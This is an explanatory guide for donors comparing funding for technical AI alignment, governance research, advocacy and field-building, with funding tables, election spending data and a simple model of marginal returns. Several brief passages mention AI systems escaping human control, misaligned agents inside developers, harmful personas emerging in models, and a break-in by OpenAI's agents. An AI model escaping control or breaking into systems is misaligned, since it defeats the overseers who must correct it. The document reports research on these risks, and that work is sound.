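# Technical AI alignment, governance or advocacy: how a non-specialist donor can choose where to give

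## What a donor is choosing between

AI safety philanthropy is giving by individuals and foundations that is meant to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. It pays for research on AI systems, the study of laws and institutions, campaigns for new rules, and training for people to do any of this work. Even a donor without a technical background has to decide whether technical research should come first. Such a donor can follow a campaign and read a policy paper, but usually cannot tell whether a piece of technical research is any good.

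Much of the worry concerns misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing aims that its developers and users did not intend. At the extreme, AI systems could end up operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this loss of control in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. From evidence published before December 2025, they judged that the systems of that time could not yet escape control in this way, but were improving in relevant abilities such as working autonomously. Misuse is a more familiar danger, as criminals already use AI for fraud and cyberattacks. In 2025, several developers also added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Competition between frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, makes both problems worse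 because it can push them to put speed before risk management.

All of this matters only to a donor who already wants to reduce these risks, and some people reject that premise. Much of the giving comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that the Trump administration has attacked the movement for promoting AI "doom", and that critics call the attack a distraction from growing public concern. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) also reports accusations of alarmism and cult-like behaviour. Advice for donors seldom defends the premise that these risks need reducing. Michael Dickens, who reviewed the field in 2025 for the research group Rethink Priorities, states as an assumption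 that misalignment could cause human extinction.

### Four things money can buy

Technical alignment research is scientific and engineering work on making AI systems act as intended and on detecting when they do not. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a July 2026 overview of this wide field, covers assessing risk (including the risk of losing control), specifying what a system is for, building it, and verifying that it works as specified.

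METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) works on detection. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a pre-release test of the model GPT-5.6 Sol and reviews of companies' own risk assessments, including one by the developer Anthropic on automated research. METR also released Hawk, its software for running tests at very large scale, for others to use, including at least one government unit. METR's *Why donate?* credits donors with two further products. The first is a pilot assessment of the danger from misaligned AI agents inside the companies that build them, in which several of the largest developers took part. The second is a measurement of how long a task AI agents can complete, which had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR's update of November 2026 put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Other technical groups study how models come to behave badly. The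 Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a much smaller organisation, spent part of 2025 on how undesirable personas emerge in language models, according to its *Center on Long-Term Risk Annual Review and Fundraiser 2025* (2025). Donations to these groups produce knowledge and tools, which reduce risk only once a developer or a regulator acts on them.

Policy research means working out which rules or institutions would reduce risk. *Annual Report 2025* (2026), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, shows what a year of this work can involve. GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice its 2024 total, ended the year with 40 full-time staff, and listed 28 publications. Some directly address the worry above, such as how outsiders could check whether AI companies keep to their own safety policies, or how a regulator might supervise frontier developers. Others are less closely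 related to it, including one that compares the cost of building a data centre in the United States and in the United Arab Emirates (about the same) and one that measures how much AI speeds up legal work. A donor concerned only about misalignment would also be funding these.

Dividing the budget by the number of papers gives about $425,000 per paper, but this figure means little because the same money also paid for a training programme and fitting out an office. Comparison with other institutes is also difficult. LawAI's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) counts more than 30 publications in a year when its staff grew from 20 to 28, while the *2025 Year in Review* (2025) from IAPS, another policy institute, emphasises more than 40 media features. Neither count shows whether an official decided anything differently.

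Advocacy means trying to get rules adopted, through lobbying, public campaigns or elections. The nonprofit ControlAI wants governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms humans at every task. Andrea (2026) reports in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* that between December 2024 and January 2026, fewer than 15 people briefed more than 200 parliamentarians, won the support of more than 110 UK lawmakers, and helped bring about two debates in the House of Lords. More than 30,000 people used ControlAI's online tools to send over 160,000 messages to lawmakers in Britain and the United States.

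These are the organisation's own figures, and they measure support. The legislative step Andrea names, as of March 2026, is an amendment that one supporter had submitted to a UK cybersecurity bill. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026) reports that the campaign had 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in devolved legislatures. The paper sensibly sets out to compare that number with the results of other British campaigns before calling it impressive.

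Field-building is recruiting, training and supporting people and organisations that will do research, policy work or advocacy. GovAI runs one of the larger programmes alongside its research. In 2025 it took 81 people into three-month fellowships (the director's note in the same report gives 74), from about 18,000 applications. Each fellow carries out a supervised project and meets people already working in the field. GovAI reports that about 60% of its alumni hold a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. That figure may overstate the fellowship's effect, since people who beat odds of roughly one in 220 might well have found such jobs without it.

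### Where the categories run together

Technical research includes designing and running tests of whether an AI model can help somebody make a dangerous pathogen. A minister can learn very little from a result such as a score on a set of laboratory questions, so somebody has to translate it into an estimate of harm. Luca Righetti of GovAI did this in December 2025. Righetti considered a scenario in which AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science graduates able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. The yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, or about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the work and arrived at similar middle estimates, all with wide uncertainty.

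That number comes from policy research, and advocates can also use it to argue their case to legislators. Dickens recommends paying people to draft template clauses requiring companies to test AI models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them. Bengio and colleagues found that most such practices were still voluntary in early 2026, but that a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of them into law. Some people and groups work at more than one stage between research and law. Markus Anderljung, who directs research at GovAI, helped draft the European Union's code of practice for the most capable models as a vice-chair, and METR gives technical assistance to the European AI Office.

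Some organisations also work in more than one category. FAR.AI, a technical research nonprofit, runs workshops and fellowships as well as research (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*). In the summer of 2025 it brought more than 150 researchers and policymakers to Washington for a conference on AI policy, according to its page for the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025). A donor to a technical organisation may therefore be funding workshops, fellowships or policy events, and has to ask which programme the money will support.

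The recipient's legal form is a clearer distinction, at least in the United States. A 501(c)(3) is a charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but the law limits its lobbying and bars it from taking part in election campaigns. A 501(c)(4) is a social-welfare nonprofit that can lobby without limit, but its donors get no deduction. A political action committee (PAC) raises and spends money to influence elections. A super PAC is a type of PAC that can accept unlimited contributions but can't give to candidates.

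Unlike research money, election money also meets opposition. In *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) describe a super PAC that set out to discourage AI regulation with more than $100 million from technology investors and an OpenAI executive. By October 2026 it was reporting no new donations for the quarter, while pro-safety PACs had become a major source of funds. The value of a gift to either side therefore depends on what the other side does next.

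### Comparing areas and comparing dollars

Donors in this field often compare problems on three factors, which Effective Altruism Concepts' *Importance, neglectedness, tractability* puts as plain questions. Importance: if people solved the whole problem, how much better would the world be? Tractability: how solvable is it? Neglectedness: how little attention does it get at present? Holden Karnofsky developed the framework around 2013 at the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Owen Cotton-Barratt turned it into arithmetic the following year:

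good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved) × (percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The three brackets are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator, which leaves good done per dollar. Donors care so much about crowding because of the third bracket. In an invented example, a $1 million gift adds 10% to the resources of a field that spends $10 million a year and 0.1% to those of a field that spends $1 billion. If the other two brackets were equal, the gift would do a hundred times as much good in the smaller field. They seldom are equal, and a field may be empty because nobody has found anything useful to do in it.

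The framework is also coarse because it rates a whole area, whereas a donor funds one organisation's next piece of work. The essay *Evaluation frameworks* accepts it as a useful guide but says that donors ultimately want to know the true marginal impact of their gift. Three more terms help with that, and the example of a food bank with one delivery van can explain them.

Marginal value is the good done by the next dollar, as distinct from the average good done by each dollar so far. Suppose a food bank spent $50,000 last year and delivered 10,000 meals, an average of $5 a meal. If its van still has room, another meal costs only the $2 for ingredients, so a $100 gift provides 50 meals rather than the 20 you would expect from the average. Once the van is full, marginal value falls below the average, because the next $100 buys food that sits in a storeroom.

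Now suppose a local supermarket has promised to cover whatever the food bank still needs at the end of the month. The $100 then saves the supermarket $100, and nobody eats an extra meal. A gift's counterfactual impact is what would not have happened without it, and here that is close to nothing, however well the food bank does its job.

Even without the supermarket, the food bank can use only so much money. If the van has space for 3,000 more meals this year, $6,000 will fill it, and if the Christmas appeal can be relied on for $4,000, the food bank has $2,000 of room for more funding. Room for more funding is the amount an organisation could spend well, on top of what it already expects to receive. Beyond that amount, the food bank needs a second van, and the calculation has to be redone with different costs.

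Real organisations sometimes publish their own version of this calculation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Giving Tuesday*, reprints a clear example from outside AI, a letter from Balsa Research, a small group that seeks reform of the Jones Act, a US shipping law. Balsa says about $250,000 would keep it running much as it is and pay for an editor, and it thinks $650,000 is the most it could realistically use in a year. The letter also lists the cost of each possible hire. AI safety groups tend to give a single figure. CLR told donors at the end of 2025 that it wanted $400,000 to meet its target budget for 2026. METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. All of these figures come from groups asking for money, and those from CLR and METR are a year old, so somebody giving in December 2026 should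 ask how much each has raised since.

These terms help separate two questions that discussions of AI giving often confuse: which area matters most overall, and where this donor's next dollar does the most good. The first may not have a useful answer, because the areas depend on one another. Just as the food bank needs both the food and the van, Dickens points out that technical and policy research reduce risk only when governments and companies adopt the results. Dickens still recommends advocacy over both kinds of research, mainly because it receives much less money. This recommendation answers the second question but leaves open whether alignment research is more important. Dickens also concedes that parts of alignment research may be underfunded and that somebody else would be better placed to say which.

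Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, makes a similar claim for grassroots campaigning, calling it arguably the most underfunded area given its urgency and potential. Gates used to campaign full-time, which brings both knowledge of the gaps and an attachment to the cause. Even if Gates is right about the funding, a donor still needs some reason to think funding another campaigner would change anything.

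The best choice also depends on the size of the gift. A donor with $5 million could pay for one of METR's lines of work for a year. The same sum would fill CLR's funding gap twelve times over, so a donor who chose CLR would have to give most of the money elsewhere. A $500 gift will hardly ever exceed an organisation's room for more funding, so the donor can look for the single best use without having to find a second one for money left over.

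## Finding out where the money already goes

The money going into AI safety has multiplied since 2024, and no single public source covers all of it. A donor can get a useful overview by combining funders' announcements, a regularly updated list of grantmakers and US election filings, as long as they note the date of each figure.

### The large funders

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder. It mainly distributes the wealth of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

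Individual grants have grown too. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, nearly as much as it committed to this whole portfolio in 2024. Its staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. Coefficient Giving also makes policy grants, but the announcement doesn't include a total for them.

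Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covers the other large funders. Manifund, a website where donors fund projects in public, last updated the list on 1 November and says many of the numbers are best guesses.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What it mainly funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | AI safety and other catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Model safety, biological and cyber defence, young people |
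| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Grants it recommends to wealthy donors |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100 million | Safety and governance in Europe and Asia |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Reducing extinction risk, including by restricting AI |
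| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | Projects that part-time evaluators choose |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15 million | $40 million | Urgent gaps |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Academic research |
| BlueDot Impact | almost nothing | $11 million | Small grants to newcomers and new projects |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not given | about $10 million | Individuals and young organisations |
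| Manifund | $6 million | $8 million | Small public projects |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2 million | $4 million | Individuals and new organisations |

The columns add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, so giving may have more than tripled in a year. Coefficient Giving's share falls from about 72% to 54%. But the 2026 figures are much less certain than the 2025 ones. About three quarters of the 2026 money expected from other funders comes from four of them (the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis), whose figures are plans or estimates. Longview's $200 million, for instance, was a target in hiring materials that it has since taken down.

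The rows also cover different things. Manifund reached $409 million for Coefficient Giving by adding up two public lists of grants, one of which includes risks other than AI. Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million covers only technical safety, security and field-building. Macroscopic's $100 million is for all its interests, including animal welfare. These differences matter little for judging whether the field has tens of millions of dollars or billions, but they matter a good deal for comparing two areas within it.

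The table leaves out some spending by companies and governments. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing power, which it valued at $250 million over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs a pooled fund of more than £27 million for alignment research, backed by Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and others. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation offer universities about $1.5 million per project for work on understanding and controlling AI systems.

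Manifund has no figure for what frontier developers spend on their own safety teams, which could be a large omission. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic intends to keep its safety research inside the company rather than move it to its new charitable fund. The philanthropic total is therefore a minimum for spending on technical work. Advocacy groups can't count on a similar contribution from the companies, whose political money goes to both sides.

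### Policy, lobbying and elections

Manifund sorts the money by funder, so it gives no separate total for policy research. GovAI, one large institute, spent $11.9 million in 2025. Several funders in the table support this kind of work. Astralis pays for LawAI's European Union team. Jaan Tallinn, who provides more than half of the money in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, wants to fund efforts towards data-centre certification, liability laws and off-switches. Neither fact shows how much money reaches policy research rather than advocacy.

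Lobbying figures are more precise but cover less. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a research and advocacy nonprofit, spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025. A spring 2026 post on an effective altruism forum compared this with more than $100 million from the AI industry, or about three hundred times as much. That sum appears to be the entire federal lobbying budget of eleven large technology companies, which also lobby on matters such as tax and competition law. A fairer comparison is with OpenAI, which spent $2.99 million in 2025, about ten times as much as the Action Fund and up from $260,000 in 2023.

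Much more money arrived in 2026. Anthropic gave $20 million in February to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that supports AI regulation, and promised another $20 million in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). The $40 million is about 130 times what the Action Fund spent on lobbying in 2025, though Public First Action can also spend it on other kinds of advocacy. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave on the condition that the money not be spent on elections.

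Election money comes from other donors. Leading the Future, the super PAC on the industry side, started with more than $100 million. Its opponents include Public First's super PACs and Guardrails Alliance, a group supported by technology workers that had raised $11.7 million by October. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, puts spending by safety groups and individual donors at $48 million for the election cycle up to mid-October.

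The most recent totals are in *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), which uses Federal Election Commission filings up to 6 November, three days after the midterm elections. AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from the industry side and $44.4 million from the other side. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) counts $250 million from cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together and attributes about $170 million of it to cryptocurrency. That leaves about $80 million for AI, which is close to Gage's total. Super PACs had to file fuller reports by 3 December, so these numbers may still change.

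| Money | Amount | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $310,000 | 2025 | forum post, spring 2026 |
| Lobbying by OpenAI | $2.99 million | 2025 | forum post, spring 2026 |
| Anthropic's commitments to Public First Action | $40 million | February and July 2026 | Reuters |
| Election spending by safety groups and individual donors | $48 million | cycle to mid-October 2026 | Curi |
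| Super PAC spending for AI regulation or against industry-backed candidates | $44.4 million | cycle to 6 November 2026 | Gage |
| Super PAC spending on the industry side | $27.9 million | cycle to 6 November 2026 | Gage |

The $48 million and the $44.4 million overlap, so adding them would count some money twice. The first includes individuals' donations, while the second is only what super PACs spent for or against candidates.

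Money raised also differs from money spent. Leading the Future finished the campaign with more than $20 million left, as Gage reports, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. The group's original budget was several times what it spent. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups by September. That total includes gifts from Anthropic, which went to a group that wants more regulation.

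National totals can also hide how concentrated the spending was. Sledge found that $21.3 million of the $50.7 million that the Leading the Future and Public First networks spent in primary elections went to supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who wrote a New York AI safety law. The federal figures exclude state elections. The forum post put Meta's 2026 spending on super PACs for state races at $65 million, more than either side of the AI debate had spent through its super PACs on federal races.

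### Is advocacy still short of money?

The spring forum post argued that a donor who would have funded research should fund lobbying and political advocacy instead. Its author looked through 158 grants that Coefficient Giving's fund for transformative AI listed for 2025 and found only three for policy work, to RAND, IAPS and Training for Good. Technical and training organisations had received tens of millions of dollars each, including nearly $40 million for MATS, a research fellowship.

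The count was wrong. A commenter pointed out that, among grants of more than $1 million alone, it had missed Coefficient Giving's support for GovAI, the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, the Center for a New American Security, Global Shield and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The author had searched the list for the word "policy", which appears in none of those names, and accepted the correction. The list was also incomplete, and by autumn Manifund counted 189 grants from the same fund for the same year.

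The author then fell back on a narrower claim that is harder to dismiss. Little of the money could pay for lobbying because, as far as the author knew, all of these recipients were 501(c)(3) charities. The only large grant to a 501(c)(4) the author could find was $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation in August 2024. Another commenter thought a group's legal form mattered less than its work, because advocacy charities such as PauseAI and Palisade were also short of money. This commenter thought most big funders avoid advocacy about extinction risk.

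So the post overstated its case on policy research, which does receive large grants. Its case on advocacy was reasonable in spring 2026, but the autumn figures weaken it. Public First Action has since received a second commitment as large as its first. In federal elections, the super PACs opposing the industry spent about 60% more than those supporting it. A donor can no longer assume that election spending on the safety side is tiny compared with the industry's.

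However, only part of the $44.4 million paid for campaigns about misalignment, because some of it came from groups that Gage calls AI populists, who care mainly about who controls AI. And $40 million of the new advocacy money comes from Anthropic, a frontier developer that the resulting laws would regulate. A donor who wants advocacy that doesn't depend on a developer may still find it underfunded.

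Gates claimed in November 2026, after the elections, that grassroots campaigning was short of money. The election totals neither support nor contradict this, since a super PAC's television advertising adds nothing to a local volunteer group's budget. There is no comparable public total for grassroots groups, so a donor has to look at the accounts of the particular group.

"Advocacy" is therefore too broad a category to judge as neglected or not at the end of 2026. Election campaigns have tens of millions of dollars, and one very large group on the safety side has a corporate backer, but independent lobbying and grassroots work may have very little money. Dickens's 2025 recommendation of advocacy needs to be checked separately for each type of work.

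### The money expected from Anthropic and OpenAI

Much more money may be coming. Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the same valuation, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Many of its 5,300 employees have also become rich, and the company matches their gifts of shares.

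These sums are far larger than the $1.85 billion in the table, but it's unclear how much will go to AI safety. Olson reports that the Public Benefit Fund will not use its shares for lobbying or political giving, and that one possible use is dealing with AI's effects on jobs. If Anthropic also keeps its safety research in-house, the fund could spend tens of billions of dollars without paying for much outside alignment research or any lobbying. The founders and employees can give their personal wealth as they choose. Some have already given to political groups, and charities working on poverty and animal welfare also hope for their support.

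Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, whom Pollard cites, estimates that leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy. Nobody knows yet what share of this would go to AI safety. A 5% share would match everything in Manifund's table for 2026, while a 1% share would add $370 million, or about a fifth as much.

The money also won't all arrive soon, because many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Even then, recipients will need people who can use the money. Kumar Garg, whose organisation Renaissance Philanthropy matches funders with scientific projects, told Pollard that spending philanthropic money well is hard and doesn't happen automatically.

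The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is further along with its plans but has published little about its safety grants. Its 26% stake in the company was worth about $130 billion in October 2026, according to Olson. In June it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a programme that also covers biological and cyber defence. By 1 November it had not published a list of recipients, and Manifund could find only three named members of the team responsible. The $250 million in the table is Manifund's guess at the eventual figure.

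Coefficient Giving expects new donors and is already acting on that. In its announcement, the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money is worth more to them now than in two years. Organisations that grow now would be ready to use the new funds. The plan makes sense if the money comes, but if it doesn't, those organisations will have taken on staff and computing costs that their existing donors may struggle to cover.

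This would most obviously happen if AI shares fell. Most of the pledges are fractions of a company rather than fixed sums, so if Anthropic's share price halved, the founders' $112 billion would become $56 billion and the Public Benefit Fund's $75 billion would become $37.5 billion. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, makes a related point about independent scrutiny. Redwood Research helped investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents, and relies on a funder whose chief executive expects much of philanthropy's growth to come from the value of companies like OpenAI.

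A crash might also reduce what existing funders can give. Tuna and Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic and moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025, so they might have less to give just as everyone else's donations fell. Ten funders offer less protection than they seem to if they all hold the same shares. The field lost a funder in 2022, when the fraud of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried came to light. One charity director told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one source.

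Some money is less exposed to a crash. Astralis takes nothing from major AI companies or their employees, and says that no single donor dominates its fund. A donor whose savings are mostly outside technology shares is also less exposed. After a crash, that donor's gift could replace lost funding, whereas today it may only add slightly to a large grant. The industry's political budget could also shrink in a crash, because much of it comes from people who invested in AI.

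### Checking one organisation's room for funding

Grant databases are the easiest place to start researching a particular organisation. Coefficient Giving lists grants by fund and year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes its recommendations after each round. In August 2026, Manifund launched Trace, a database that by 1 November covered $3.5 billion across more than 4,900 grants from over 800 funders. Searching for the organisation's name shows who has funded it, how much they gave, and often for how long.

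Failing to find a grant is less informative than finding one. Manifund notes that Coefficient Giving's public database was missing the $160 million for Resolution, the Redwood grant of more than $70 million, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. A donor relying on the database in November would have missed some of the largest grants in the field. Lightcone Commons had also apparently decided its first round without publishing the results. One of the few public signs was an announcement by Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company, that it would receive $275,000.

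Published figures also change, and sources can disagree. Within two weeks in autumn 2026, Coefficient Giving's public total for one fund's 2025 grants fell from $97 million to $85 million, probably because staff changed the date or category of some grants. The database of the former Long-Term Future Fund lists 700 grants worth $30.6 million, but the fund's payout data show 823 grants worth $35.5 million. Discrepancies like these are normal, so a donor shouldn't read much into a gap of a few per cent.

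Double counting causes the opposite error. Suppose Coefficient Giving grants $100,000 to BlueDot Impact, which passes it on to somebody starting a safety project. A list of both grants would total $200,000, but only $100,000 would have reached the field. This happens in practice. Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot $25.6 million in 2025, and BlueDot now makes its own grants. The Long-Term Future Fund likewise put around $2 million into the first Lightcone Commons round before closing.

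The same donors can also fund several grantmakers. Moskovitz and Tuna are the main source of Coefficient Giving's money. Moskovitz also provides $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and contributes to Lightcone Commons. Tallinn supports the last two as well. An organisation with grants from all three may appear to have three independent supporters when it depends on two people.

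Dates and payment terms need similar care. Redwood's $70 million is for two years, or about $35 million a year, but a database could record it all in the year of the award. Announced commitments also may not have been paid yet. By late September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes, and had paid out nearly $200 million.

Applications give some idea of demand that existing funders don't meet. The best recent example is grantmaking.ai, a project under Manifund that distributed $1 million in July 2026. It received 581 applications and funded 33, or fewer than 6%, with an average grant of about $30,000. The low acceptance rate alone is weak evidence of a severe funding shortage, because it doesn't show how many of the rejected projects were good. Staff screened out 143 applications, and reviewers endorsed only 91.

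If all 33 successful projects were among those 91, 58 endorsed projects got no money from this round. At the same average size, they would have cost about $1.8 million, which is a lot for a small donor but only about 0.1% of the $1.85 billion the field expects to spend. Lightcone Commons imports applications from grantmaking.ai, so some of these projects may have found money elsewhere, and adding up applications across rounds would count some people twice.

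Projects like these may go unfunded in a rich field partly because funders lack staff time, which Coefficient Giving describes as the main limit on its own growth. It usually finds grants through its own research rather than through open applications, and assessing a $30,000 project can take much of the effort of assessing a far larger one. Small projects could therefore have room for more funding even while well-known organisations have as much as they can use. But a donor who can't assess small projects either will need somebody else's judgement, because the fact that a project was overlooked doesn't show that it is good.

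A donor can get a rough answer from the databases and a better one from the organisation itself. The donor should ask how much it has secured for the coming year, which renewals it expects, and what it would do with an extra sum the size of the planned gift. For example, a research group with a budget of $2 million for 2027 might have $1.2 million in hand and have asked its largest funder for another $600,000. Its room for more funding is $800,000 if that funder refuses and $200,000 if it agrees, so the donor needs to know when the decision is due.

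The funder's likely response to the gift matters too. A large funder that has promised to cover any shortfall is in the same position as the food bank's supermarket. The group can often say whether it has such an arrangement. If it won't, a donor can ask whether it cut a programme the last time it missed its fundraising target, or whether an existing funder made up the difference.

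## Comparing one more dollar in each area

Spending figures don't show how much one more dollar would change the chance of a good outcome. A small model worked out by hand can't show that either, but it does show how a donor's beliefs about AI affect the choice of where to give.

### Two chances multiplied together

Let s be the chance that adequate safety techniques exist by the time the world needs them, and a the chance that developers use them, by choice or because the law requires it. If a good outcome needs both, its chance is s × a. Technical research mostly raises s, while policy research and advocacy mostly raise a. Field-building raises one or the other a few years later, depending on the work its trainees do.

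Because the two chances multiply, raising one helps more when the other is high. Suppose s is 0.8 and a is 0.1, meaning that good techniques probably exist but hardly anybody uses them. Adding one percentage point to a raises the chance of success by 0.8 points, while adding one to s raises it by 0.1. Now suppose the values are swapped, so that developers would probably use good techniques but nobody has found them. A point added to s through research then helps eight times as much as a point added to a.

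Pessimism about alignment alone therefore doesn't favour advocacy. If a donor lowers their estimate of s from 0.3 to 0.05, any gain in adoption is worth a sixth as much, while a gain in s is worth the same as before. Dickens is more hopeful about policy than about research, partly because researchers seem nowhere close to solving alignment. That argument also requires either that research money barely raises s or that policy can help even without the techniques. Dickens holds a version of each claim, and regards a moratorium on frontier AI development as the best outcome.

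Some research raises both chances, a and s, because cheap techniques are easier to adopt than expensive ones.

### What the next dollar adds

The model also needs a rule for how fast returns diminish. The usual assumption is that they are logarithmic, meaning that every doubling of spending adds the same amount. If F is current yearly spending on an area and k is its tractability (how far the chance rises for a given percentage increase in spending), the next dollar raises the chance by k/F. When spending triples, the next dollar is worth a third as much. Weighting each side by the other chance gives the comparison, with k_s and F_s for research and k_a and F_a for advocacy:

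technical research wins when a × k_s/F_s is greater than s × k_a/F_a

Cotton-Barratt argued for logarithmic returns in a series of essays at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and meant the argument to cover lobbying for a range of related policy changes as well as research. An area might contain many separate problems that cost anywhere from $10,000 to $100 million to solve, with about as many in each tenfold band of cost. If the hard problems are no more valuable than the easy ones, solving all the problems in one band does about as much good as solving those in the band below, but costs ten times as much.

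People rarely know in advance which problems are easy, so Cotton-Barratt also modelled a field that works on all of them at once. With 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, doubling the resources from 1,000 units to 2,000 cut the value of the next unit by a factor of 1.4. Under logarithmic returns, the factor would be 2. With 200 problems it was 1.9, so the logarithmic rule held up fairly well. The United States has approved new drugs at a roughly steady rate while spending on them grew exponentially. This is some real-world evidence for the rule, though the drug industry may have slowed down for other reasons.

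The rule is least reliable in new areas, and most of AI safety is new. One study that Cotton-Barratt cites counted leading contributors to scientific fields and found logarithmic growth in mature fields but square-root growth in young ones. An extra dollar in a field with a tenth of the money achieves about 3.2 times as much under a square-root rule, compared with ten times as much under the logarithmic rule. The first money in a field may achieve less than either rule predicts. *A cause can be too neglected* describes how a new organisation working on a subject nobody has studied must first build up the knowledge from scratch with a staff of beginners.

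Thresholds cause a different problem. Nobody could have developed a Covid vaccine and delivered it to billions of people for $2 million, so raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing by itself. Laws also have thresholds, since a bill either passes or fails. Broi, in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, points out that the money that takes a campaign past the threshold does far more than the money before it. But donors seldom know where the threshold is, so their expected returns rise more smoothly. If a bill might need anything from $1 million to $1 billion of campaigning, and each doubling of spending in that range is equally likely to be the one that gets it passed, expected returns are logarithmic again.

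The formula k/F also leaves out timing. A gift that arrives a week after the vote can't affect it, however little money the campaign had. Research can also come too late. Dickens's report describes much current safety work as most useful if transformative AI, meaning AI that radically changes society, is more than 15 years away. A donor who expects it sooner should lower k for any project whose results would arrive after that.

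### A worked example

In an invented example, s and a are both 0.3, so the chance of success is 9%. Research receives $1 billion a year and advocacy $100 million. Tractability is 0.1 for both, so doubling spending on either would add about seven percentage points to its own chance.

A gift of $1 million increases research spending by 0.1% and raises s by 0.0001. Multiplied by a, that increase adds 30 in a million to the probability of success. The same gift increases advocacy spending by 1% and raises a by 0.001, which adds 300 in a million. The gift to advocacy adds ten times as much only because less has already been spent there.

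Advocacy can also do harm, for example by turning a safety law into a partisan cause or by persuading more people that AI is worth building. If the gift has a 30% chance of doing as much harm as it would otherwise have done good, its expected value falls to 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 of the original figure, or 120 chances in a million. Advocacy's lead over research then shrinks from tenfold to fourfold. Research carries a similar risk, since some safety work also makes AI more useful and may speed up its development. A 10% chance of equal harm there would reduce research's figure from 30 to 24 chances in a million and raise advocacy's lead to fivefold.

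Leaving that last refinement aside, suppose research is four times as tractable as advocacy. Its figure then rises from 30 to 120, equal to advocacy's. A donor could reach the same tie by assuming advocacy is less tractable, because only the ratio matters. But research with a tractability of 0.4 would gain about 28 percentage points from one doubling of its budget, which few people would expect. A tie is more believable if doubling the advocacy budget would add less than two points.

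### Halting development

In the calculation so far, advocacy helps only by getting developers to use safety techniques. It could also work without any technique, if governments stopped companies from building the dangerous systems and kept them stopped. If the chance of this is h, the chance of success becomes h + (1 − h) × s × a.

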